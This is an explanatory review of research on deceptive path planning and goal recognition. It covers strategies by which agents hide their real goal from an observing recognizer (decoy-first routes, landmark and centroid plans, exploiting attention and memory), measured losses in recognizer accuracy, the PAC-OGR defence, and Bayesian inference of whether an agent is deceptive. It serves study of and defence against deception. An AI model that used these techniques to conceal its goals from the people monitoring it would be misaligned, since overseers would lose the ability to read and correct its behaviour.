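There is a limit to how far any path can get. Suppose the reading room and the records room are 10 steps apart, each is 12 steps from the main door, and the visitor wants the records room. The recognizer in effect compares, for each room, the distance still to go minus the distance from the main door. Let a be the distance from the door to the real goal, b the distance from the door to the decoy, and m the distance between the two. On the shortest route between the rooms, a visitor r steps from the real goal is m − r steps from the decoy. The two goals tie when

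r − a = (m − r) − b

which gives

r = (m + a − b) / 2

Here r is (10 + 12 − 12) / 2 = 5. Masters and Sardina call this distance the radius of maximum probability. When the visitor is less than 5 steps from the records room, the recognizer must rank that room first, whatever route the visitor took. This also holds away from the direct route between the rooms, because a location x steps from the records room is at least 10 − x steps from the reading room. The visitor, who starts 12 steps from the records room, can therefore get at most 7 steps closer before the recognizer gets the goal right for good. A real grid may have no location at exactly this distance, in which case the formula gives a lower bound.

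The radius depends on the choice of decoy. If the reading room were 8 steps from the door instead of 12, the radius would be 7, and if it were 18 steps away, the radius would be 2. A decoy directly beyond the real goal gives a radius of zero, since the visitor can walk to the records room on a shortest path to both. A decoy on the way to the real goal is much less useful, because the cover ends as soon as the visitor passes it. With several decoys, the smallest radius applies, so adding goals to the recognizer's list can only help the deceiver.

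Unequal priors change the radius. If nine in ten visitors go to the reading room, the radius falls from 5 steps to about 3.9 under the exponential formula with β = 1, which helps anyone secretly heading for the less popular room.

### The price of a deceptive route

The simplest strategy is to go to the decoy first and then to the real goal. In the building, this takes 22 steps instead of 12. A human guard who sees the visitor walk past the reading room knows at once that it was not the destination, but the formula does not account for the fact that the visitor didn't stop there. Three steps later, at β = 1, the formula still gives the reading room a probability of 0.98.

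Masters and Sardina also tried three strategies that give shorter routes. In all three, the agent heads for a target point on the route between the goals, at the edge of the radius. In the first, it goes straight there, which may take it through places where the recognizer ranks the real goal first. The second uses a search that prefers locations nearer the decoy. The third removes every truthful location from the map before searching, so the route is deceptive all the way to the target point.

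They compared these strategies on 50 problems using video game maps, with three extra candidate goals placed at random. The percentages below are the shares of routes that were deceptive at two points on the way to the radius.

| Route | Mean cost | Deceptive halfway to the radius | Deceptive just before the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| Decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
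| Straight to the target point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| Target point, preferring the decoy's side | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| Target point, truthful locations removed | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Going to the decoy first made the path 74% longer than the shortest one. Removing the truthful locations was just as deceptive and made the path only 15% longer. Finding that path took about 700 times as long as finding one straight to the target point, but most of that time was spent calculating probabilities, which an agent that knows the map can do in advance.

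The first row shows that, halfway to the radius, 40% of the shortest paths were deceptive by this definition, although nobody had designed them to mislead. A recognizer that picks the wrong goal early on may be observing an honest agent whose best route starts out towards somewhere else.

The rationality measure gives little protection against these routes. If an agent heads to a decoy first, the measure stays at 1 until the agent reaches the decoy. Judging by the mean costs, it would still be at least about 0.87 when an agent using the last strategy in the table reached its real goal.

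### Deceptive plans that are not routes

Many plans, such as a schedule for delivering packages, are not routes on a map. Price and colleagues developed 12 strategies for planning problems in general, four of which use landmarks.

- The most-similar strategy finds the false goal that shares the most landmarks with the real one, achieves that goal in full, and only then pursues the real goal.
- The shared-landmarks strategy achieves only the landmarks that these two goals have in common before it turns to the rest of the real goal's landmarks.
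- The combined strategy does the same but adds the landmarks that only the false goal needs before it finishes the real goal.
- The most-common strategy works through the real goal's own landmarks, starting with those that the most candidate goals share.

The other eight strategies send the agent through an intermediate state on its way to the real goal. Four use a centroid, which is a state with the lowest average cost of reaching the candidate goals. The other four use a minimum covering state, which minimises the highest cost of reaching any candidate goal. Each group has a standard version, one that maximises the costs instead, one that considers only the real goal and the candidate closest to the start, and one that leaves the real goal out of the calculation, which draws the agent towards the false goals.

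Price and colleagues do not count ambiguity as deception, so they call an action truthful if it could begin an optimal plan for the real goal from the current state, and deceptive otherwise. Their deceptive quantity is the share of a plan's actions that are deceptive. Their deception cost is the share of the plan's total cost that exceeds the cost of an optimal plan. The deception score is deceptive quantity divided by deception cost, or zero if the plan has no extra cost.

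In one example, an agent collects keys and opens padlocks on a grid, and the optimal plan costs 24. The most-similar strategy produces a plan that costs 48 and contains 14 deceptive actions, so its deceptive quantity is 0.29, its deception cost is 0.5 and its score is 0.58. The shared-landmarks strategy produces a plan that costs 30 and contains 4 deceptive actions, so its deceptive quantity is 0.13, its deception cost is 0.2 and its score is 0.67. The second plan scores better because its deception cost is lower, even though it contains much less deception.

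These measures don't depend on any particular recognizer, which is useful when the deceiver doesn't know which one the observer uses. But they measure wasted effort rather than the observer's mistaken beliefs. Under these measures, a lost visitor who doubles back is acting deceptively, but the grid agent is not when it steps up to suggest goal M while following a shortest path to L.

Price and colleagues also tested the strategies against Mirroring, the ratio method of Vered and colleagues, and against a version of Mirroring that also tracks landmarks. They used three domains: the grid with keys, stacking lettered blocks into words, and logistics, in which trucks and planes move packages. Each domain had 10 problems of increasing difficulty, with three candidate goals per problem. Each table entry gives the mean plan cost, then the share of steps at which Mirroring did not rank the real goal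 first, then the same share for Mirroring with landmarks.

| Strategy | Grid | Blocks | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan | 6.8; 0.72, 0.31 | 8.0; 0.54, 0.33 | 13.7; 0.44, 0.40 |
| Decoy first | 14.0; 0.92, 0.83 | 17.7; 0.87, 0.79 | 21.3; 0.90, 0.91 |
| Most similar landmarks | 15.6; 0.88, 0.85 | 21.9; 0.89, 0.79 | 22.3; 0.90, 0.91 |
| Shared landmarks | 6.8; 0.72, 0.31 | 13.0; 0.61, 0.40 | 17.5; 0.64, 0.40 |
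| Combined landmarks | 15.8; 0.88, 0.84 | 25.6; 0.80, 0.67 | 27.9; 0.81, 0.86 |
| Centroid | 10.8; 0.79, 0.69 | 10.8; 0.60, 0.42 | 16.7; 0.48, 0.41 |
| Centroid without the real goal | 11.6; 0.85, 0.73 | 12.6; 0.60, 0.57 | 22.9; 0.83, 0.78 |
| Minimum covering state, closest goal | 8.2; 0.85, 0.75 | 12.0; 0.65, 0.41 | 16.0; 0.69, 0.54 |

In logistics, the most-similar strategy raised the error rate from 0.44 to 0.90 for the first recognizer and from 0.40 to 0.91 for the second, while the mean plan cost rose from 13.7 to 22.3. If every action costs one unit, the recognizers ranked the real goal first at about 2 steps per plan, down from about 8, so the extra steps alone don't explain the higher error rates. Tracking landmarks did not protect the second recognizer in this domain.

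But in logistics, the older decoy-first strategy did equally well at a slightly lower cost. The landmark strategy's only advantage there was that it produced a plan in 1.4 seconds instead of 2.6. The centroid and covering-state strategies took between 14 and 151 seconds.

Plans with a higher cost generally deceived the recognizers more often, but a small increase in cost sometimes made a large difference. In the grid domain, the covering-state strategy in the last row added only 1.4 to the mean cost and more than doubled the error rate of the recognizer that tracks landmarks, from 0.31 to 0.75. In logistics, the same strategy had the highest deception score, 0.85, although it misled both recognizers much less often than the decoy-first strategy did. An agent that must hide its goal regardless of plan cost would therefore choose badly if it relied on the score.

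The optimal plans again show that a recognizer can be wrong without being deceived. Their deceptive quantity is zero by definition, yet in the grid domain Mirroring failed to rank the real goal first at 72% of steps. Some of these failures were probably ties on very short plans. With 10 problems per domain, small differences between strategies mean little, but the jump in the logistics domain is too large to dismiss.

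### What does the deceiver need to know?

In *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022) model an observer by its priors, the costs it thinks the agent is minimising, and how efficient it expects the agent to be. Their planner gives each location a penalty that rises with the probability of the real goal and falls with the probability of the leading decoy. It then finds the behaviour with the lowest expected total penalty. To produce ambiguity instead, it penalises differences between the goals' probabilities. The method also works when the results of actions are uncertain.

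The expected efficiency works like β in Ramírez and Geffner's formula. If the observer expects almost random behaviour, deception achieves nothing, and the planner returns a shortest path. An observer could defend against deception by setting β close to zero, but the recognizer would then be useless for honest agents too.

Savas and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows the observer's costs and expectations, and they leave the effect of errors in that knowledge to future work. When the priors are equal, β doesn't affect how the recognizer ranks the goals, so an agent that only wants a decoy ranked first doesn't need to know it. The agent does need to know which goals the recognizer is considering, because the recognizer assigns no probability to a decoy outside that set.

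Time limits also restrict deception. In a case study using real travel times on Manhattan streets, the agent had to arrive on time with a probability of at least 0.8. It headed for the decoy first when it had 40 minutes, but took a shortest route when it had only 30.

An agent that knows nothing about the recognizer can still make its behaviour uninformative. Price and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Kulkarni, Klenk and others in which the agent follows the same plan whichever goal is real and departs from it only at the last possible moment. Until then, the observations are the same for every goal, so no recognizer can use them to identify the real one, even if its designer knows the method. A recognizer that assumes honesty may still favour one goal, but it will do so whether or not that goal is the real one. To hide its goal this way, the agent gives up the best route to it.

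Other methods exploit what the observer can't see. In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) generate plans that hide a goal from a partially informed adversary or make it clear to a teammate. In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019), they try to do both at once. In their example, a truck must deliver two of four packages, and factories A and B hold two each. A friendly observer can tell which factory a package came from, but an adversary cannot tell the packages apart. If the truck loads both packages from factory A, the friend knows which pair it is delivering, while the adversary still has to consider all six possible pairs. This works only if the agent knows what each observer can see and already knows.

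Bernardini et al. (2020) point out that the best strategy for a single trip is to choose the plan that conceals the goal for longest, but if the agent always does this, an observer who watches many trips could learn the strategy. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu et al., 2026) addresses the case of repeated trips.

### Do deceptive routes fool people?

People are good at inventing deceptive routes. Masters and Sardina cite a pencil-and-paper study in which participants imagined they were under surveillance and drew a route that would not give away their destination. The researchers identified 38 distinct strategies, including heading straight for a decoy.

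Savas and colleagues tested whether deceptive routes also mislead people. In their first study, 320 people each saw part of one route on a 9 × 9 grid with obstacles and guessed which of two goals the agent wanted. Routes from the new planner produced wrong guesses 10 times as often as the shortest path, and twice as often as an earlier method that improves a route by small adjustments. The decoy-first strategy also clearly outperformed the earlier method. Both the new planner and the decoy-first strategy misled people until about halfway along the route.

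In the second study, 240 people chose among four goals. The new planner significantly outperformed the decoy-first strategy, but this is weak evidence about how it compares with the best of Masters and Sardina's methods. Savas and colleagues used the decoy closest to the real goal. That decoy lay on a shortest path to the real goal, so the decoy-first route was simply a shortest path. Masters and Sardina's formula selects the decoy with the smallest radius, which need not be the closest one. The study also didn't test Masters and Sardina's strategy of removing truthful locations.

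In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) told 69 people that the agent might try to hide its destination, then asked them to judge routes from 40 maps after seeing 25%, 50% or 75% of each route. The deceptive agents used two kinds of dissimulation. One agent chose steps that kept several goals plausible while still making progress towards the real one. The other mixed useful steps with steps that made little sense for any goal, using a measure based on Masters and Sardina's work on irrational agents.

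Even with the warning, people were less accurate overall than a recognition algorithm that assumed honesty, and after 25% of the route their accuracy was close to chance. They also tended to misjudge honest agents early on, presumably because they expected the apparent destination to be a decoy. After 75% of the route, the deceptive agents still misled them on average. On maps with three goals, however, people were more accurate at that point about the ambiguous agent than about the honest one, by less than 3%. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to noise.

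Against the algorithm, the strategies mostly reduced the real goal's lead without reversing it. Liu and colleagues subtracted the real goal's probability from that of the leading false goal, and the average difference was −0.24 for honest agents, −0.16 for ambiguous ones and −0.009 for the most irrational ones. The irrational routes sometimes had more than four times the path cost of the honest ones. The participants had little incentive to try hard, so a trained guard might do better.

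### Exploiting attention and memory

The radius of maximum probability limits how an agent can affect the results of a particular formula, but not what a person might believe. Masters and colleagues therefore proposed extended goal recognition, which predicts the goal a fallible observer is likely to think the agent has, whether or not the observer is right. A deceiver can use this prediction to plan.

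The extended model uses each result as the next prior, so first impressions persist. In one example, an agent zigzags between goal 3 and goal 1, then arrives at goal 2. Under an ordinary formula with β = 0.1, the most probable goal changes at almost every turn, but goal 2 ends in first place with a probability of 0.49. The extended model still gives goal 3 a probability of 0.96 after the agent has reached goal 2. So if the observer has already settled on another goal, the real goal may not look most probable even inside its radius.

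The model also allows for limited attention. When several events happen at once, the observer notices and remembers only one. Which one depends on how noticeable each event is and how well it fits a rational plan, given what the observer remembers. The agent can therefore arrange a distraction, such as a noisy accomplice, or stage a false sequence of events that makes more sense than the real one.

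Masters and colleagues work through a case in which an agent moves towards goal 2 by an indirect route while staging a direct approach to goal 3. The model uses the rationality measure to judge how well each event fits a rational plan. This helps the deceiver here, because the staged event fits better at every step. The observer therefore remembers only the staged sequence and becomes 99% sure of goal 3.

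In the model, the observer's memory of each event also weakens over time, and the observer forgets the event once the memory's strength falls below a threshold. If the observer forgets where the agent started, they treat the earliest location they remember as the start and calculate every cost difference from the wrong place.

In a companion article, Masters and colleagues support these ideas with examples from stage magic. In one trick, the magician asks a spectator to memorise one of five cards, appears to remove it, and shows that it is missing from the remaining four. The spectator paid too little attention to the other cards to tell whether they have changed. Audiences fall for such tricks even though they expect to be deceived, which suggests that suspicion alone is a weak defence.

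The psychology behind these examples is well established, but the formulas are less so, because Masters and colleagues demonstrate them on constructed cases and do not fit them to people's actual guesses. A recognizer connected to cameras also doesn't forget or get distracted in this way, although the guard who decides whether to believe its output does.

### Planning the deception along the way

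Most of these planners work out the whole route before the agent sets off and must start again if something changes. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) presents one that plans only a few steps ahead. At each stage, the agent lists the short paths it could take next and scores each on progress towards the real goal, with a penalty for revealing that goal. The score can also account for deadlines and smooth movement. The agent then picks a path at random, favouring those with better scores, follows some or all of it and repeats the process.

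This allows the agent to change its decoy, its deadline or even its real goal mid-route, without any training. A visitor could start towards the reading room, find the corridor closed and switch to another decoy. A group of agents can also plan together by adding costs that depend on one another's actions. In simulations, Fang and colleagues found that the short-range planner could match the best route from Savas and colleagues' planner, which plans the whole journey.

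The deceiver's random choice follows the same exponential rule that cost-based recognizers use to model a roughly rational agent. The deceiver differs from that model only in its costs, which include a penalty for revealing its goal. Fang and colleagues still assume a passive observer who expects the agent to take an optimal path, so their simulations do not show how the planner would perform against an observer who adapts.

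## How much accuracy do current recognizers lose to deceptive plans?

Price and colleagues tested each of their deceptive strategies on only 10 problems per domain. Serina, Chiari and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Deception and Interference in Online Goal Recognition Systems*, ran a larger test, with 350 problems in each of four domains. They also measured performance when the agent is honest but someone tampers with the observations. Both recognizers performed fairly well under tampering but badly under deception.

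The four domains are Blocksworld (stacking blocks), Depots (moving and stacking crates), Driverlog (assigning drivers and trucks to deliveries) and Logistics (moving packages by truck and plane). In all four, the recognizer receives every action as it happens and predicts the agent's goal after each one.

### The two recognizers

The first recognizer, ORL (Online Recognition with Landmarks), comes from *Towards Online Goal Recognition Combining Goal Mirroring and Landmarks* (Vered, Pereira and colleagues, 2018). It works out the landmarks of each candidate goal in advance and marks them off as the agent achieves them. A goal's score is the share of its landmarks achieved so far, so a goal with 6 of its 10 landmarks achieved scores 0.6. ORL also drops goals that no longer seem compatible with the observations. Vered, Pereira and colleagues note that a recognizer that never drops goals does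 not risk overlooking the correct one.

The second, CLERNET, is a neural network that reads the actions one at a time and keeps a memory of earlier ones. Serina, Chiari and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Goal Recognition through Deep Learning*, trained it on 55,000 examples per domain, using non-deceptive plans from an ordinary planner. After each action, the network scores every fact that could be part of a goal, such as "block B is on block A". CLERNET adds up these scores over the plan so far and picks the candidate goal whose facts have the highest total. If the network assigns high confidence to a fact, CLERNET resets the totals of facts incompatible with it, so later evidence can override earlier evidence.

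Serina and colleagues use two measures. "Ranked first" is the percentage of actions after which the recognizer identifies the real goal. "Convergence" counts only the final unbroken run of correct answers. If the recognizer is right after the first of six actions, wrong after the second and third, and right from the fourth onwards, its ranked-first score is 4/6, or 67, and its convergence score is 3/6, or 50. Even with honest agents, scores stay well below 100, because early actions often fit several goals.

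### Tampering compared with deception

In the tampering tests, an intruder corrupts the observations without affecting the agent. After each action, the intruder attacks with a fixed probability of 10%, 15% or 20%. Depending on the test, the attack inserts a fake action, removes a real one, or replaces a real one with a fake. A fake can be any action in the domain, including one that would be impossible at that point.

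In the deception tests, the observations are accurate but the agent's behavior is misleading. Serina and colleagues used two strategies from Price and colleagues. In the most-similar landmark strategy, the agent achieves a false goal first. The centroid strategy uses a centroid calculated from three candidate goals, including the real one.

Each entry below gives the ranked-first score and then the convergence score, averaged over the four domains.

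| Condition | ORL | CLERNET |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent, accurate observations | 43.6; 41.7 | 50.3; 46.5 |
| Fake actions inserted | 39.7; 37.4 | 48.6; 43.5 |
| Actions removed | 38.1; 36.5 | 46.7; 42.7 |
| Actions replaced | 36.5; 33.9 | 44.7; 39.5 |
| Centroid deception | 28.8; 25.8 | 37.1; 31.6 |
| Landmark deception | 11.1; 6.0 | 18.6; 11.8 |

The worst form of tampering reduced ORL's ranked-first score by 16% and CLERNET's by 11%, while landmark deception reduced them by 75% and 63%. ORL's convergence score of 6.0 means that, on average, it converged on the real goal only for the last 6% of the plan.

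Landmark deception lowered scores most in Logistics, where ORL fell from 43.6 to 8.4 and CLERNET from 51.2 to 13.1. CLERNET still scored higher than ORL in every domain. This is a little surprising, because its developers warned in 2025 that learned recognizers can be sensitive to their training data and that symbolic ones are more robust. But CLERNET also started higher, and the two lost almost the same number of points, about 32 each.

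### Why robustness to noise does not carry over

A deceptive agent's early actions all support the same false goal, so the misleading evidence accumulates. Random errors don't favour any particular goal, so the fake actions may suggest different goals while the agent's real actions continue to support its real one.

An example using the landmark score shows how this happens. Suppose the real goal and the decoy have 10 landmarks each and share 6 of them. When the agent achieves the decoy, the decoy scores 1 and the real goal scores about 0.6. Landmarks stay marked once achieved, so the decoy's score never falls. The real goal can only tie with it when the agent achieves the real goal's last landmark. ORL can avoid this problem by dropping the decoy from its list, but its convergence score suggests that it rarely did so early. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão,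 Oren and colleagues, 2026) describes this steady accumulation of landmarks as the reason such recognizers improve as they see more of a plan. When the agent is deceptive, the accumulation also preserves the recognizer's early mistake.

CLERNET also accumulates evidence, and its training probably makes it more vulnerable to deception. Its training labels link each action in a plan to the parts of the goal that the action eventually helped to achieve. In a deceptive plan, many of the early actions contribute nothing to the real goal, a pattern the network could not have learned from its training plans.

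Tampering is also easier to detect than deception. If a camera feed shows a visitor in the lobby and the next image shows the same visitor opening a cabinet in the records room, one of the two observations must be wrong. A deceptive agent actually does everything the observer sees, so the observations contain no such contradiction.

The two cases are not fully comparable, however, because the intruder chose fake actions at random and corrupted at most about a fifth of the observations, whereas the deceptive agent planned a whole stretch of behaviour around one purpose. An intruder who inserted only actions that pointed to a single false goal might reduce accuracy much more, but Serina and colleagues did not test this. Their results show that robustness to random errors is a poor guide to robustness against deception, but they do not show that tampering is harmless.

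### A defence: PAC-OGR

Serina and colleagues also built a defence, PAC-OGR, which works with either recognizer. They knew of no earlier study of defences against deceptive planning. PAC-OGR filters the observations before they reach the recognizer and adjusts the goals' scores afterwards.

The filter first checks whether the observed actions form a possible sequence. If they do not, it calculates the percentage of each action's preconditions that earlier actions have satisfied and the percentage of its effects that later actions rely on. It keeps an action if either percentage exceeds the threshold and deletes the rest. Serina and colleagues chose the thresholds using 50 separate problems, favouring values that rarely deleted a genuine action.

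The filter has no effect on a deceptive plan, because the plan is a possible sequence of actions. Any protection against deception has to come from PAC-OGR's score adjustment. After every action, it estimates the total length of the agent's plan for each goal by adding the number of actions so far to an estimate of how many more the goal would need. If the agent is heading straight for a goal, this total stays the same. An action that makes no progress raises it by 1, and one that leads directly away raises it by 2.

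PAC-OGR fits a straight line to the recent totals and finds its slope, a, treating a negative slope as zero. It then multiplies the goal's score by

1 − arctan(a) / (π/2)

A slope of 0 leaves the score unchanged, a slope of 1 halves it, and a slope of 2 reduces it to 30%. PAC-OGR decides how far back the line should go by discarding the oldest totals until the correlation between the remaining totals and time is above 0.95.

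Suppose a visitor who secretly wants the records room walks 7 steps down a shared corridor, turns left and walks 5 steps to the reading room, then turns round and walks 10 steps to the records room. If PAC-OGR's distance estimates are exact, the total for the records room is 12 until the visitor turns left, then climbs to 22 at the reading room. PAC-OGR keeps the last eight totals (12, 12, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 and 22), finds a slope of 1.55 and multiplies the records room's score by 0.37. The total for the reading room has stayed at 12, so its score is not penalised, and at this stage the defence has made the deception more effective.

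After the visitor turns round, the total for the reading room, which is the decoy, rises by 2 with every step. Three steps later, the reading room's multiplier has dropped to 0.36, but the records room's has only recovered to 0.47 because the fitted line still includes the walk to the reading room. If the recognizer initially gave the decoy a much higher score, the decoy may still have the highest score.

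### What the defence recovers, and where it hurts

PAC-OGR raised ORL's average ranked-first score from 28.8 to 33.8 under centroid deception and from 11.1 to 16.1 under landmark deception. These gains recovered about a third of what ORL had lost to centroid deception and 15% of what it had lost to landmark deception. The largest gain was in Depots, where ORL's score under centroid deception rose from 31.2 to 40.0.

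The defence helped CLERNET much less. Its score rose from 37.1 to 38.7 under centroid deception and from 18.6 to 19.6 under landmark deception, but its convergence score under centroid deception fell from 31.6 to 30.4. CLERNET therefore named the real goal slightly more often but settled on it later.

In Logistics, PAC-OGR reduced CLERNET's ranked-first score under both kinds of deception. ORL's ranked-first score barely changed under centroid deception. Under landmark deception, it fell from 8.4 to 7.9, and ORL's convergence score fell from 3.9 to 2.6.

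The filter recovered about a point when the intruder inserted fake actions, but when the intruder removed real ones, it lowered ORL's score from 38.1 to 37.4 and CLERNET's from 46.7 to 45.9. The scores drop because a missing action can make a later, genuine action look impossible. If the cameras miss the visitor picking up a key, the filter may delete the observation of the visitor unlocking a door. In Blocksworld, the filter also deleted some valid actions when the intruder replaced real actions with fakes, which slightly reduced both recognizers' scores.

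The average gain against replaced actions was only 0.2 points for ORL and 0.5 for CLERNET. The largest improvement that Serina and colleagues list for CLERNET, from 42.3 to 46.7 in Logistics, may be a misprint, because with 42.3 the four undefended domain scores average 44.0, not the 44.7 they report.

It is also unclear how much accuracy, if any, PAC-OGR loses when the agent is honest. Serina and colleagues list identical scores with and without it for honest plans, in every domain and for both recognizers. The filter should leave these plans unchanged, but the score adjustment would probably change at least some rankings. They may have repeated the undefended scores.

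### How much of the loss could any recognizer avoid?

Some of the loss is unavoidable for a recognizer that sees only actions. If a deceptive agent begins with the same plan that an honest agent would follow to the decoy, the recognizer sees the same actions in both cases, so it has to give the same answer and must be wrong about at least one of the agents. If deceptive agents are rare, naming the decoy is the better inference, even though it counts as an error in these tests.

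Researchers who design environments to make goals easier to recognize measure a similar limit, called worst-case distinctiveness. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) defines it as the largest number of steps an agent can take before revealing its goal. In the building, it is 7 for honest visitors who take the shortest route, because both routes share the first 7 steps. A deceptive visitor can extend the misleading part of the route to 12 steps by walking to the reading room first.

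The recognizer can do better once the agent has reached the decoy and carried on, because an agent that wanted the decoy would have stopped there. PAC-OGR does not use this evidence directly and reacts only as the agent's distance from the decoy grows. A rule that eliminated any goal the agent had reached and then abandoned would react sooner, but an agent could evade it by turning back just before reaching the decoy.

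The plan lengths that Price and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss is avoidable. In their Blocksworld problems, optimal plans had an average length of 8.0 and landmark-deceptive plans 21.9. If achieving the decoy takes about as many steps as achieving the real goal directly, then about 63% of the deceptive plan comes after the decoy. A recognizer that never named the real goal before that point, but afterwards matched ORL's Blocksworld score of 36.8 on honest plans, would score about 23. On the deceptive plans, ORL scored 11.5, or 19.5 with PAC-OGR. By this estimate, a recognizer could avoid nearly half of the loss in Blocksworld.

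The same calculation for Logistics gives a score of about 17, while ORL scored 8.4, so only about a quarter of the loss there looks avoidable. These figures combine two different sets of problems and assume that the real goal is as easy to recognize after the decoy as in an honest plan. They still suggest that a perfect score against these plans is impossible and that current recognizers are too slow to shift away from the decoy.

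When centroid deception puts the agent in a state equally close to three goals, a recognizer with no other evidence can only guess, and would be right about a third of the time. Other evidence could improve on this. For example, *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze* (Le, Singh and Miller) combines a person's movements with where the person looks.

### Other tests of learned recognizers

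Cao and colleagues also tested a neural network, of the same general type as CLERNET, against deceptive agents. They first trained it on honest routes across grid maps with five candidate goals, then had it name the goal after seeing between 40% and 60% of each route. Liu and colleagues' ambiguous agent misled it fairly well at first, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the network's limited exposure to deceptive behaviour. The network improved as it learned from repeated encounters, so the initial weakness came at least partly from its training data.

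Other recent tests leave out deception. Elhadad and colleagues, for example, did not test GRAIL on agents trying to mislead it. Language models have shown some ability to detect deception in conversation. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) cites work by Yoo and Kim in which a language model read transcripts of Mafia, a party game where some players conceal their role, and identified those players significantly more often than chance. That task relies on what people say, but a recognizer that watches a plan can use only actions.

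Gusmão and colleagues tested language models on plans, but only on accurate observations of ordinary plans. They gave four models a description of the domain, the candidate goals and some or all of the agent's actions, but no examples. Averaged over four domains, a landmark recognizer included the real goal among its top-ranked goals in 45% of problems when given a tenth of the actions, and in 99% when given all of them. GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, rose from 47% to 79% over the same range. The older GPT-4o scored 44% with a tenth of the actions, 32% with 30% of them, and 45% with all of them.

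These differences could matter against a deceptive agent, because a model that responds strongly to each new action may respond just as strongly to misleading ones. GPT-4o might lose little accuracy to deception, but only because it gains little from seeing more of the agent's actions.

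## Can an observer tell a deceiver from an irrational agent?

An observer who sees only actions often cannot tell a deceiver from an irrational agent, because both can produce the same actions. The observer then has to rely on how common each kind of agent is. Other signals, such as where the agent is looking, can help, but an agent who knows about them may fake those too.

### Five explanations for one detour

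Suppose the reading room and the records room are each 12 steps from the main door and 10 steps apart. A visitor walks straight to the reading room, turns round at its door and walks to the records room. At least five explanations fit:

- **Deception.** The visitor wanted the records room all along and went to the reading room to mislead the guard.
- **Confusion.** The visitor wanted the records room but misread the signs.
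- **An unknown cost.** The visitor wanted the records room, but the direct route has stairs, or passes the desk of someone the visitor would rather avoid.
- **An unlisted goal.** The visitor is looking for a friend and is checking every room.
- **A change of mind.** The visitor wanted the reading room, found it full and decided to do another errand first.

A camera fault could produce a record similar to that of a deceptive or irrational agent. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) treats unreliable observations as a separate problem, because an observer should discard a recorded action that never happened but has to explain an odd action that did.

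Once the visitor has turned round, they are heading for the records room under all five explanations, so a guard who only needs to know which door to watch can ignore the differences. The differences matter if the guard has to decide whether to stop the visitor or whether to take their next move at face value. They also matter before the visitor turns, when a deceiver already wants the records room but a person who will later change their mind still wants the reading room. The usual recognizer cannot represent a change of mind because, as Masters and Vered found, the default assumption is a single goal that never changes.

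### Inferring the goal and the agent type together

A recognizer can allow for these possibilities by assigning probabilities to pairs, each made up of a goal G and an agent type T:

P(G, T | O) = α · P(O | G, T) · P(G, T)

This is Bayes' rule again, with α as the constant that makes the results sum to 1. The recognizer gets the probability of a goal by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it, and gets the probability that the agent is deceptive by doing the same for the pairs that contain the deceptive type.

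Researchers already use this kind of calculation for other hidden facts about an agent. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a model that infers an agent's goal and beliefs together. The model lists every combination of goal and starting situation, weights each by its prior probability, and multiplies that weight by the probability of each new action under that combination. A recognizer can do the same with agent types if its designer can specify how each type behaves.

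Suppose a visitor is heading for either the reading room (goal A) or the records room (goal B), and only the records room needs guarding. The cameras record the visitor on a path that is optimal for A. An honest visitor to A would take this path with probability 0.9, and an honest visitor to B with probability 0.05. A deceptive visitor to B, who is using the reading room as a decoy, would take it with probability 0.9. The prior probabilities of honest A, honest B and deceptive B visitors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively.

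| Goal and type | Prior | Probability of the path | Product | Probability after seeing the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| B, honest | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| B, deceptive | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The products sum to 0.56, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The records room therefore has a probability of about 0.20. A recognizer that assumes everyone is honest would use the same observations and the same prior of 0.5 for each room, but 0.05 as the probability of the path for every visitor to B. Its products would be 0.45 and 0.025, which give the records room a probability of about 0.05. Allowing for deception makes the records room about four times as likely.

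A recognizer that considers only honest agents assigns deception zero probability, and no amount of evidence can raise it. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a paper on agents that reason about one another, similarly defines deception as leading the victim to a wrong belief about which of a set of possible types the deceiver belongs to. In one of its examples, a buyer hides a preference so that the seller will lower the price of the item the buyer wants. The seller can avoid the mistake only if the types the seller considers include a buyer who is hiding a preference.

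Joint inference also needs the whole route, because how a visitor reached a spot is evidence about their type. A recognizer that uses only the start and the current location, like the one Savas and colleagues model, loses this evidence.

### Deceivers and confused visitors

The same method can compare a deceiver with someone who is lost. Suppose a lost visitor looking for the records room picks one of ten routes at random, including the observed one, which leads straight to the reading room. The lost visitor takes that route with probability 0.1, and the deceiver takes it with probability 0.9. If the two types are equally common, someone seen taking it is nine times as likely to be a deceiver as to be lost, because a lost person rarely walks straight to the wrong room.

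In most buildings, though, confused visitors greatly outnumber deceptive ones. If the ratio is 50 to 1, the odds of confusion against deception are 50 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.9, so confusion is between five and six times as likely. The tidy route is still evidence of deception, but not enough to outweigh the prior odds.

Some confusion is systematic. If a misplaced sign sends people looking for the records room to the reading room, a confused visitor follows the deceiver's route with a probability of about 0.9, and the route no longer helps an observer tell the two apart. A deceiver can also pretend to be lost by stopping to read signs and doubling back. A recognizer that models irrationality only as random error will tend to interpret an honest but systematic mistake as a plan, because it assigns such mistakes a very low probability.

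### Why watching for longer may not help

In the worked case, the odds that the visitor is a deceiver and not an honest visitor to the reading room are 0.09 to 0.45, or 1 to 5. These are also the prior odds, 0.1 to 0.5. Each new action multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two explanations:

new odds = old odds × P(action | B, deceptive) / P(action | A, honest)

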